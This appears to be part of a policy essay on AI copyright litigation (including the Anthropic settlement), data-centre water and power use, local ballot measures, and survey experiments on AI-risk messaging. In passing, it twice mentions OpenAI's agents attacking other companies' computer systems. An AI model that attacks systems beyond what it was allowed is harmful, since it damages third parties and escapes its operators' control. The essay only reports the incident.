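American law allows some copying without permission if the use is "fair". Judges weigh four factors together:

1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial.
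2. The nature of the original work.
3. How much of the work the user copied.
4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

A use counts as "transformative" if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York let Google scan entire books for a search engine, partly because readers saw only short snippets, which were no substitute for the books.

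| Case | What the developer did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Trained Claude on books and kept more than 7 million pirated copies in a "central library" | Training was fair use, but keeping the pirated library was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Trained its Llama models on authors' books | Fair use, because these authors offered too little evidence of harm to their market |
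| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, September 2026 | Used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool | Not fair use |

The judges in the first two cases agreed that training a chatbot is highly transformative, but they disagreed about competition. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup thought it would be "unthinkable" to make people pay each time they drew on a book they had read. In the Meta case, Vince Chhabria warned of "market dilution", in which a model trained on novels produces so many new ones that human novelists earn less, even if none of the new books resembles theirs. He therefore thought developers would generally have to pay copyright holders for training. Meta won because the authors suing it had barely raised market dilution.

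The Ross ruling was the first by an American appeals court on AI training, although the judges called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, explains that it may not decide the chatbot cases because Ross's system did not generate text, the summaries were not very creative, and Ross competed directly with the company that owned them. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, nevertheless thinks the case should worry chatbot developers. He writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright holders.

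### The government sides with OpenAI

The most closely watched case combines lawsuits by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide the fair use question without a trial. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November and had not decided the question by the middle of that month.

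The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, urged Stein to find that training is fair use. It argues mainly that he should judge training separately from outputs. Training reveals nothing to the public, so it cannot replace a newspaper article, and if a model later recites one, a court can treat that as a separate use. The department called the theory of market dilution "deeply flawed", because copyright protects an author's own expression and has never protected authors from competition in the same genre. By Chhabria's logic, the department argued, Joan Didion would have owed Hemingway money every time she published, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how his sentences worked.

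Unlike an AI model, Didion could not write thousands of books a day, and that difference worried Chhabria. The department also treats outputs inconsistently. It considers them irrelevant when it asks whether training harms the market, but it counts the stories and songs that people will make with the finished models among the benefits of training. It could reply that copyright law does not recognise competition from dissimilar works as a harm. Chhabria conceded that dilution had never decided a case.

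The statement does not bind Stein, though such filings can be influential. Axios reports that the statement surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. According to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), it also departs from the views of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, whom the administration has tried to fire. The law professor Matthew Sag independently supports the statement, writing in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) that the department "mostly gets it right".

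### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. Damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The company settled instead, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

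Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 per book, which is four times the usual legal minimum of $750 and a small fraction of the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. By April, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 percent of the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a calculation that $3,127 will remain for each claimed book after fees and expenses. If a publisher still holds the rights, it normally takes half. Several appeals, including two from law firms that want a share of the fees, could delay the payments.

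The settlement covers only Anthropic's copying up to August 2025. Authors can still sue over what Claude produces and over anything the company does later. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training, as the authors' lawyers stressed in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). It also did not decide whether training is fair use. Anthropic says Alsup's ruling "remains the law today", but other judges do not have to follow it.

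Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it keeps its models. Accounts differ on whether it trained those models on the files. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says the company used pirated books to train Claude. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, Anthropic maintains that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it has sold.

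The case supports the safety argument's claim that lawsuits are a suitable way to settle copyright disputes. The administrator reached potential owners of 99.5 percent of the listed books, and the judge could compare the payment with amounts already set by law. Anthropic could also afford the total, which is about 0.15 percent of the trillion-dollar valuation it was hoping for in September. But $3,000 is the price of settling a piracy claim, and nobody yet knows what a court would make a developer pay for training on a book it had bought. The settlement also excludes books not registered with the Copyright Office in time, so many authors whose work Anthropic pirated will get nothing from it.

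### Copyright as a brake on development

The Justice Department warned that compulsory licensing would hamper innovation and help foreign competitors. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could agree that licensing would hamper innovation and see that as a benefit.

If the courts rejected fair use, developers would need permission for much of their training data, and the negotiations might delay new models. But developers could also use works out of copyright, works they had already licensed, and synthetic data, which other AI models generate. Models can also learn by practising tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Their ability to break into computer systems probably comes much more from code and practice than from novels or newspapers.

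Copyright does not protect facts, either. A developer that could not copy a virology textbook could pay someone to explain the same facts in new words. Copyright law therefore cannot keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. If Barnett is right, a shortage of data could even make AI harder to align.

Courts are also slow. The New York Times sued in December 2023 and still had no ruling on fair use almost three years later, while Amodei expects dangerous capabilities within months.

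Copyright might also make training too expensive. If OpenAI had to pay the Anthropic rate of $3,000 for each of the 10.8 million works, the bill would be $32.4 billion, or $8.1 billion at the $750 minimum. Licences would probably cost less, since a news article is worth less than a book and both rates are payments for breaking the law. Even the larger bill is only about 3 percent of a trillion-dollar company's value, though a university or a small start-up could not pay it. The Justice Department itself argues that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and those are the companies that worry people who fear a catastrophe. Having fewer rivals might ease the race, but the leading companies would still be competing.

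A jury could impose a much heavier penalty. At the maximum of $150,000 a book, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion for the books in the settlement alone. That might have crippled the company, but its rivals could have carried on. The size of such a penalty depends on how many registered works a developer has infringed, not on how dangerous its models are, so a reckless company that had licensed every work it used would owe nothing.

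Paying authors would not make a model safer, because a licensed copy of a novel has the same words as a pirated one and the model learns the same things from both. Shavell's argument for liability depends on firms taking more care to prevent a harm when they may have to pay for it. Copyright liability makes them more careful about where they get their books, but not about whether their models are safe.

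Disclosure is a more promising link between copyright and safety. California already has a disclosure law, AB 2013, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on copyright. Lawsuits can uncover more, as when the case against Anthropic revealed the company's pirated library. But what lawyers find often stays confidential. PayAuthors notes that the full version of the news publishers' October brief is under seal.

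A safety evaluator would also need different information than a novelist who wants to know whether her book is in the training data. The evaluator would look for instructions for growing a dangerous virus, or answers to the tests that the model will later take. One law could require enough detail for both. But nobody could have learned from even a complete list of the data that OpenAI's agents were going to attack another company, so the evaluator would still have to test the model itself.

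### Consent and livelihood

Creators' complaints about consent and competition would justify their demands just as well if everyone knew that AI could never escape human control.

Creators do not all want the same thing. Hendrix lists the Writers Guilds and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA among the groups supporting the case against OpenAI, while the Authors Alliance and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. sided with OpenAI. Comments on Writer Beware's post are also divided. One person calls the settlement a "miscarriage of justice" that lets thieves off easily. Another says a relative who writes scholarly books is happy to have Claude use the books in its answers and to be paid for the piracy.

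People who disagree this much have good reason to want a choice, and payment alone does not give them one. Under a collective licence, a writer can be paid for training that nobody asked her about. If developers had to get permission first, she could refuse whatever the price. That requirement would limit development more than a fee would, but its purpose would be to respect her decision. In a brief that the actor Cate Blanchett joined, the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency argue that training licences are workable. The Justice Department took no position on whether they are.

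Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position*, treat creators' livelihoods as part of AI safety. They cite a study in which job posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators appeared, and they recommend collective licensing and royalties. Creators gain little from calling this a safety issue, because they have a claim to payment either way, and the safety label invites people to judge that claim by how dangerous AI is.

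Copyright can protect artists' right to refuse the use of their work in training more easily than it can protect their livelihoods. An illustrator could withhold all her work and still lose commissions to a model trained on pictures that other artists had licensed. Chhabria's theory of market dilution comes closest to recognising this harm, but the illustrator could not use it against a developer that had never copied her work, so she would need the same help as anyone else who had lost a job to AI.

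## How much water AI uses and what data-centre limits achieve

Estimates of data centres' water use vary enormously, even though water looks like the easiest of the everyday concerns to measure. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, reviewed 31 studies and found that the assumptions in the American ones could produce figures for 2030 that differ by a factor of 24. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count.

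### Cooling towers and power stations

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. In a typical large data centre this happens in three steps:

1. Air or liquid passes over the chips and carries the heat away.
2. A second loop, usually of chilled water, absorbs that heat.
3. A third loop takes it outdoors, often to a cooling tower, which sprays the warm water through moving air. Some of the water evaporates and the rest goes round again.

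Most of the water a data centre loses on site evaporates in the cooling tower. A company can therefore truthfully advertise "closed-loop" cooling for its chips while a tower outside evaporates a lot of water. The closed loops themselves need little water. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre takes as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

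Companies can avoid evaporating water by using dry coolers, which work like a car radiator. Dry coolers have usually needed more electricity than evaporative cooling, although newer AI chips that tolerate warm coolant may reduce the difference.

Generating a data centre's electricity also uses water, because coal, gas and nuclear plants mostly rely on it for cooling. A town that requires dry cooling protects its own supply, but may increase water use at a power station elsewhere.

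Withdrawal is the water taken from a river or aquifer, and consumption is the part that isn't returned. A power plant that takes 100 litres from a river and puts back 98 has withdrawn 100 litres and consumed 2. Masanet cites published withdrawal figures of more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour at some plants, while the consumption figures for similar plants are all below 5.

### From one query to the whole country

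*AI and the Water Wasting Machine* (Boyd, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said a ChatGPT query uses about one fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, or a third of a millilitre. The estimate comes from the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and it excludes the water used in training.

*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) estimated annual water consumption at 472 American sites. Hyperscale data centres are very large and run cloud services as well as AI, so the totals cover both. Dividing the totals by 472 gives the average per site.

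| Water consumed in a year | On site | Generating the electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 472 sites | 74 billion litres | 226 billion litres | 300 billion litres |
| Average site | 157 million litres | 479 million litres | 636 million litres |

Under other assumptions about efficiency and workload, the national total ranges from 205 to 451 billion litres. The average site evaporates about 430,000 litres a day. At Altman's rate, that would be enough for 1.3 billion queries.

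Guidi and Dominici compare the national total with the residential water use of a metropolitan area of 2 to 3 million people. That works out at 270 to 410 litres per person per day, which looks like the amount delivered to homes. Much of that water goes back down the drain, so they are probably comparing water consumed with water supplied. Masanet warns against this, and found that only 7 of the 18 studies making such comparisons did so on a reasonably fair basis.

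A farm is a better comparison, because crops consume much of the water they receive. If an irrigated alfalfa field in a desert consumes four feet of water a year, or about 4.9 million litres per acre, the average data centre consumes as much water on site as 32 acres of alfalfa. This excludes water consumed by the power stations that supply the data centre or the farm.

The average site also has a capacity of only about 42 megawatts. A 1,000-megawatt AI campus with the same cooling would match the water use of about 750 acres. Interrupted Thoughts' *Follow Up on AI Use Environmental Concerns* (2025) cites an alfalfa farmer's remark in The New Yorker that the farm uses more water than the data centres going up nearby, which is easy to believe given these numbers.

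### Why the published figures disagree

Most estimates use some version of the same formula:

water consumed = E × (w + p × g)

E is the electricity the computers use and w is the water the site consumes per kilowatt-hour of it. The site also needs electricity for cooling and other equipment, so p is its total electricity use divided by E. The last term, g, is the water consumed in generating each kilowatt-hour. To show how far estimates for 2030 could diverge, Masanet combined low and high forecasts of electricity demand with the lowest and highest values of the other three terms that he found in American studies:

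| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| E, electricity for computers | 295 billion kWh | 612 billion kWh |
| w, water on site | 0.22 litres per kWh | 2.5 litres per kWh |
| p, total electricity divided by E | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| g, water for generation | 1.11 litres per kWh | 7.6 litres per kWh |
| Water consumed in 2030 | about 405 billion litres | about 9,670 billion litres |

Electricity demand accounts for only a factor of two in the difference. The rest comes from assumptions about cooling and power stations, some of which are very old. One projection for 2030 used a figure for power stations based on data from 1995 to 2000.

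Hydropower's water use is especially hard to estimate. Water evaporates from the reservoir behind a dam, but the same reservoir may also prevent floods and irrigate farms, and some of the water would have evaporated without a dam. A kilowatt-hour of American hydropower consumes either 84 litres or about 4, depending on how much of the evaporation researchers attribute to electricity. Guidi and Dominici use 8 litres. Leaving reservoirs out would reduce their national total from 300 billion litres to 202 billion.

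Other figures are too high for these choices to explain. Amir (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, reports 10.4 million acre-feet, 43 times Guidi and Dominici's total for the whole country. Even if those data centres used twice as much electricity as all 472 hyperscale sites, they would have to use about 55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour to reach that figure. The figure may include water that power plants withdraw and return, or water used to generate electricity for other customers.

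The best-known error is the thousandfold one in Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI*, which Andy Masley corrected. Confusing litres with cubic metres could cause an error of that size. Hao issued a correction but kept her water chapter's main argument, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*. The essay concludes that people hold on to the water objection because it makes them feel morally secure. That may explain why bad figures spread, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular town has enough water.

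### What national averages leave out

The critics' best reply is that water shortages are local. Rosa and Sangiorgio (2026), in *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas*, compared the locations of 9,347 data centres worldwide with monthly water supplies. A quarter were in places with at least one month of scarcity a year, and 15 percent in places with five months or more. Reservoirs can cover one dry month, but longer shortages usually mean drawing down rivers and groundwater. In the United States, two-thirds of the data centres built since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026).

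A data centre in a dry place may consume little water there if it uses dry coolers. Oracle promises closed-loop cooling and fuel cells that need little water at Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex planned in southern New Mexico, where drought has reduced the state's largest reservoir to 1.3 percent of capacity. But construction also needs water, and in August the state's Supreme Court temporarily stopped the project from using a new well that would have supplied millions of gallons for it, as Weissert and Montoya Bryan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *In a divided America, the left and right unite*.

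Annual figures also don't show water use on the hottest days, when cooling towers evaporate the most and other demand for water is also high. A town has to build its pipes and pumps to meet demand on those days. Only one of the 31 studies in Masanet's review calculated this peak demand.

Residents often can't check a company's promises, because many large operators do not publish water use for individual sites. Guidi and Dominici had to assume that all 472 data centres cooled their computers equally efficiently, so they could show where the risk is greatest but not how much water any one site uses. A data centre that keeps its figures secret may not use much water, but the secrecy is a good reason to require disclosure, which would cost companies very little.

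Critics are right that growth makes today's share of water use a poor guide to the future, but today's figure could overstate the future share as well as understate it. The Water Foundation puts current on-site consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year and cites projections of 60 to 110 billion by 2030. Masanet's lowest assumptions imply about 17 billion gallons in 2030, or hardly any growth. The outcome depends largely on how many new sites use dry cooling, which local officials can influence through building permits.

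Some critics accept that AI's water use is small but still object to it. Boyd imagines a machine that uses water to spin a wheel connected to nothing, which would be wasteful however much water golf courses used. He is right that comparisons cannot show whether water is put to good use. But his objection depends on AI being worth very little, so it won't persuade someone who thinks AI is useful. Interrupted Thoughts raises a more practical question about who benefits. Masley weighs a data centre's water use against the taxes it pays, but in heavily indebted countries that money may go to foreign lenders instead of local services.

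### Electricity bills and the grid

Data centres take a much larger share of the United States' electricity than of its fresh water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) lists a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute that they will use 380 to 790 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, or about 9 to 19 percent of the roughly 4,200 billion the country uses now. Data centres take under half a percent of its fresh water.

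Households can pay for part of this growth. If a utility spends $1 billion on power lines and substations for a data centre and recovers 40 percent of the cost from its 500,000 household customers, each household pays $800, or $40 a year for 20 years before interest. Households may have to pay more if the data-centre company abandons the project after the utility has built the lines. But a company that covers the whole cost and then buys power steadily for decades could reduce other people's bills by sharing the cost of the existing grid.

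Water systems have a similar problem. According to the Water Foundation, municipal systems supply 97 percent of data centres' water, and residents can end up paying for the upgrades. A rule that makes developers pay for the equipment they need would deal with both complaints.

The evidence that data centres raise utility prices is better for some places than for the whole country. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, writes that data centres have contributed to soaring utility prices nationwide. They may have, but fuel costs, storms and ageing equipment also raise bills. A resident who can show that her utility charged her for a data centre's power lines has a stronger case than one who cites the national average.

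### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election reference site Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC also counted 41 measures, in ten states.

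Aziz Huq, a law professor, gives the figure as 46 out of 47 in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026). The difference is six local votes earlier in the year, all of which went against data centres. Mahoney's "nearly 40" comes from a tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centres. That rule may have excluded one or two measures.

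Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed data centres. Nine of the 40 results were not legally binding, and one of the others only requires developers to offer financial guarantees in return for tax breaks. Mahoney's statement that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted every planned facility is therefore too strong.

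Forty out of 41 also exaggerates how united the country is. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, and a town usually votes on data centres only after somebody there has started a fight about them. National polls are a better guide, and they still show strong opposition. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48 percent of them strongly. (The 48 percent is a share of everyone Gallup asked.)

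The ballots did not ask voters for their reasons, so the reasons given here come from reporters, campaigners and polls. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Huq mentions water, the grid and noise. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* says the cause of the protests is "not anti-AI sentiment".

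The votes are therefore good evidence that people object to what data centres do to their neighbourhoods, but they don't tell us much about whether people want limits on frontier AI. Huq hopes to connect the two. He thinks fears about water, jobs and debt all arise from the industry's strategy of building AI at enormous scale, and he wants opponents to move from local votes to state rules and eventually national ones. That could happen, but voters who have won lower bills may see no reason to continue.

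### Would fewer data centres make AI safer?

Developers need computing power to train frontier models, so a severe shortage of data centres would slow them down, which someone who fears a catastrophe would see as a benefit. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) warns that the effects on AI capacity "could be substantial".

A rough calculation suggests how large the delay might be. If the industry's computing power doubles every year and restrictions remove a fraction f of it, the industry reaches any given level late by this many years:

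log₂(1 / (1 − f))

The Water Foundation reports that local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 projects worth $41 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is 6 percent of the $700 billion it expected companies to spend on American data centres that year. Losing 6 percent of computing power would cause a delay of about a month. If cancellations continued at the same rate all year, the loss would be 23 percent and the delay about four and a half months.

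The real delay is probably much shorter, because a company that is short of computing power can protect its most important training run by giving customers less, or it can build somewhere else. Ken Winston, a lawyer for the Sierra Club in Nebraska, thinks communities should be able to refuse data centres, but he told the Associated Press that "they're going to happen somewhere".

Relocation can make other problems worse. Interrupted Thoughts raises the concern that rich communities will keep data centres out, and that the centres will end up in poorer communities with less control over how developers use the land. If construction moves abroad, American officials may also find it harder to inspect the computers or stop a dangerous training run.

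Wider bans would be harder to avoid. MultiState also reports that Ohio voters may decide on a statewide ban on data centres that need 25 megawatts or more, and that 23 states allow citizens to propose such measures. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. If many large states adopted such bans at once, developers could run short of sites with enough power, and the delay could far exceed the few hours that Arvind Narayanan estimated for a ban in one state.

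### Siting rules and training limits

Instead of limiting data centres, a law could limit training runs directly, for example by requiring companies to get approval before using more than a set amount of computation to train one model. The two approaches differ in most of the ways that matter for catastrophic risk.

| | Local siting rule | National limit on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | New buildings above a certain size, power demand or water use | Large training runs, wherever they take place in the country |
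| Data centres that already exist | Usually exempt | Covered |
| A company that moves to another state | Escapes the rule | Is still covered |
| Ordinary computing, such as hospital records | Restricted if it needs a new building | Unaffected |
| Neighbours' water and bills | Can protect them | Does little for them |
| Enforcement | Officials can see the building | Officials need to know what the computers are doing |

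Under a siting rule in Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily, Bonatesta reports. These thresholds are sensible for protecting a town, but they would apply equally to a data centre that streams films, and they would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in a building it already owns.

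A fixed limit on training computation would gradually stop covering dangerous models, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, or split training across several sites to make it harder to detect. A country that limits training at home still has to worry about training abroad.

Data centres could help with enforcement, because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. A government could require owners to report large clusters of AI chips and let inspectors verify how developers use them. Neither measure would require a construction ban. A campaigner who wants lower bills and safer AI can ask for both a siting rule and a training limit. Food & Water Watch, for example, now asks for a construction moratorium and a pause on advanced AI.

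## What experiments show about attention and persuasion

A vote against a data centre does not show whether the voter also wants limits on training frontier models. Survey experiments can get closer to an answer. Researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions, so a large difference in the answers probably comes from the texts. Recent studies bear on two disputed claims, the distraction argument and the claim that the public will act on jobs, children or the environment but not on extinction.

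### Extinction headlines and present harms

If talk of existential risk distracts people, those who have just read about it should worry less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting any answers. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

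The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants, including those who had read these headlines, were much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about extinction.

This is good evidence against a large distraction effect in individuals. People were already very worried about present harms, so their worry had plenty of room to fall. The sample was big enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points, though it could easily have missed a fall of one. If researchers split 10,800 people into three equal groups and about half said they were worried about biased AI, chance alone would rarely make two of the groups differ by more than 2.3 points. Hoes and Gilardi's three separate experiments were more complicated than this, so the example gives only a rough idea of their precision.

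Reading headlines in a survey is also a much weaker form of exposure than following the news. Coxon's resignation stayed in the news for weeks, and long exposure could have effects that brief exposure does not. Hoes drew a modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones.

The result is weaker evidence about newsrooms and legislatures. A survey participant can say she is worried about everything, but an editor has one front page and a committee chair has a limited number of days for hearings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, count the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but say the experiments don't settle what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

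The experiments make it less likely that extinction warnings distract legislators by distracting voters. If the warnings made voters lose interest in biased hiring software, legislators would have less reason to regulate it, but Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of that loss of interest. The warnings could still distract legislators directly, through lobbyists or the legislators' own reading. Researchers could test for this by counting hearings and bills on current harms before and after a surge in extinction coverage, and comparing the counts with those from places with lighter coverage.

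### Eighteen messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, which often doesn't lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and wanted the public to demand rules on AI.

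A survey tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling. The average respondent saw each message three or four times. Forcing people to choose prevents them from rating everything highly, which is a common problem in surveys.

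Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and Transformer's article on the safety movement repeated this. In the detailed results, however, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

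Weapons of mass destruction scored higher than extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the low score does not apply to catastrophic risk as a whole. A campaigner for testing frontier models could talk about weapons and stay close to the purpose of the law.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down the average. This happened to mental health, where one message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme still mattered more than style. That is plausible for jobs and children, which did well however the researchers presented them, but other messages about extinction might do better than the three they tested.

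A ranking also doesn't show how much the themes differ in practice. Suppose 30 percent of people would sign a petition after a message about jobs and 28 percent after one about extinction. Jobs would rank first, but a campaigner who chose extinction would lose few signatures. If the second figure were 2 percent, the ranking would be the same, but the campaigner would lose most of them. The scores measure how strongly people preferred one message to another, and the test didn't require anyone to sign anything.

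The focus groups give reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce the most action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the danger as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A message can therefore be compelling because it describes a private problem, yet give people no reason to call a legislator.

### Why extinction might not persuade

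Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations for the poor performance of extinction messages:

- **Death.** People avoid reminders of their own mortality, and become defensive when they can't.
- **Exponential growth.** People underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, so a forecast of rapid AI progress feels unrealistic.
- **Personal experience.** People pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

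The message test did not check any of these explanations. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the strongest version of the first, that people generally dismiss reminders of death, because their participants became more worried about catastrophe after reading headlines about it. But people could accept that a danger is real and still feel that they can do nothing about it, which would fit both studies.

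Fear of nuclear war is another difficulty, since it was also a fear of mass death, yet it mobilised large numbers of people. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people in the early 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. If they are right that experience makes the difference, extinction messages might do better after a serious AI incident. Their test took place in October 2025, well before OpenAI's agents attacked real computer systems, so its ranking may already be out of date.

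### Social Change Lab's trial

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a larger trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

These scores compare the harms with one another, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act on extinction. More than a quarter of participants did sign a real petition for AI regulation. This is stronger evidence than a promise to act, although signing during a survey takes very little effort. The overall figure also doesn't show which harm led people to sign.

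Extinction came last in both this trial and the American test, even though they used different methods in different countries. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in Britain. The American test did not include an environmental message, so nobody knows whether one would have beaten jobs there too.

The trial also shows why worry and action need separate measures. Environmental harms ranked highest for willingness to act, although AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports Social Change Lab's finding about concern and infers from it that warfare is the issue most likely to produce protests. But people can be horrified by autonomous weapons and have no idea what to do about them, whereas they can attend a public meeting about a proposed data centre.

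This trial is probably the large British study that Andrew Ng cites in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He does not name the group behind it, but what he says about extinction, warfare and the environment matches this trial. His remark that jobs and harm to children motivate people to act sounds more like the American test, so he may have combined the two.

Ng distrusts this kind of message testing, and Social Change Lab did set out to help campaigners. On Manifund, a website where researchers seek donations, it asked for $52,750 to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It planned to test messages about harms such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and to measure whether people signed a petition or joined a campaign group. The researchers therefore had a reason to find a message that worked, but no obvious reason to find that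 messages about extinction didn't, since extinction is the main fear of many of the campaigners they wanted to help. This makes their result about extinction more credible.

Social Change Lab also acknowledged in the proposal that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it. One reason is that opponents reply in public debate, while participants in the experiment read about AI's environmental harms without hearing a company respond that the new data centre will use dry coolers and pay for its own power lines.

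### An hour at Harvard

A slogan is a poor way to explain why someone might lose control of an AI system, and people may respond differently when they hear the argument at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives some evidence of this. The event, on 11 March 2026, began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event.

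The median answer to the question about human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent, while the average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Participants chose from seven broad ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

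People who already knew the argument changed their minds least:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject before. Only two of the self-described experts lowered their estimates, so the result in their row could easily be due to chance.

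These data are weak evidence of how the public would react. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction, and no comparison group heard a different talk. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who took the first survey did not take the second. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the final survey, the increase would look larger than it was. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may want to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey.

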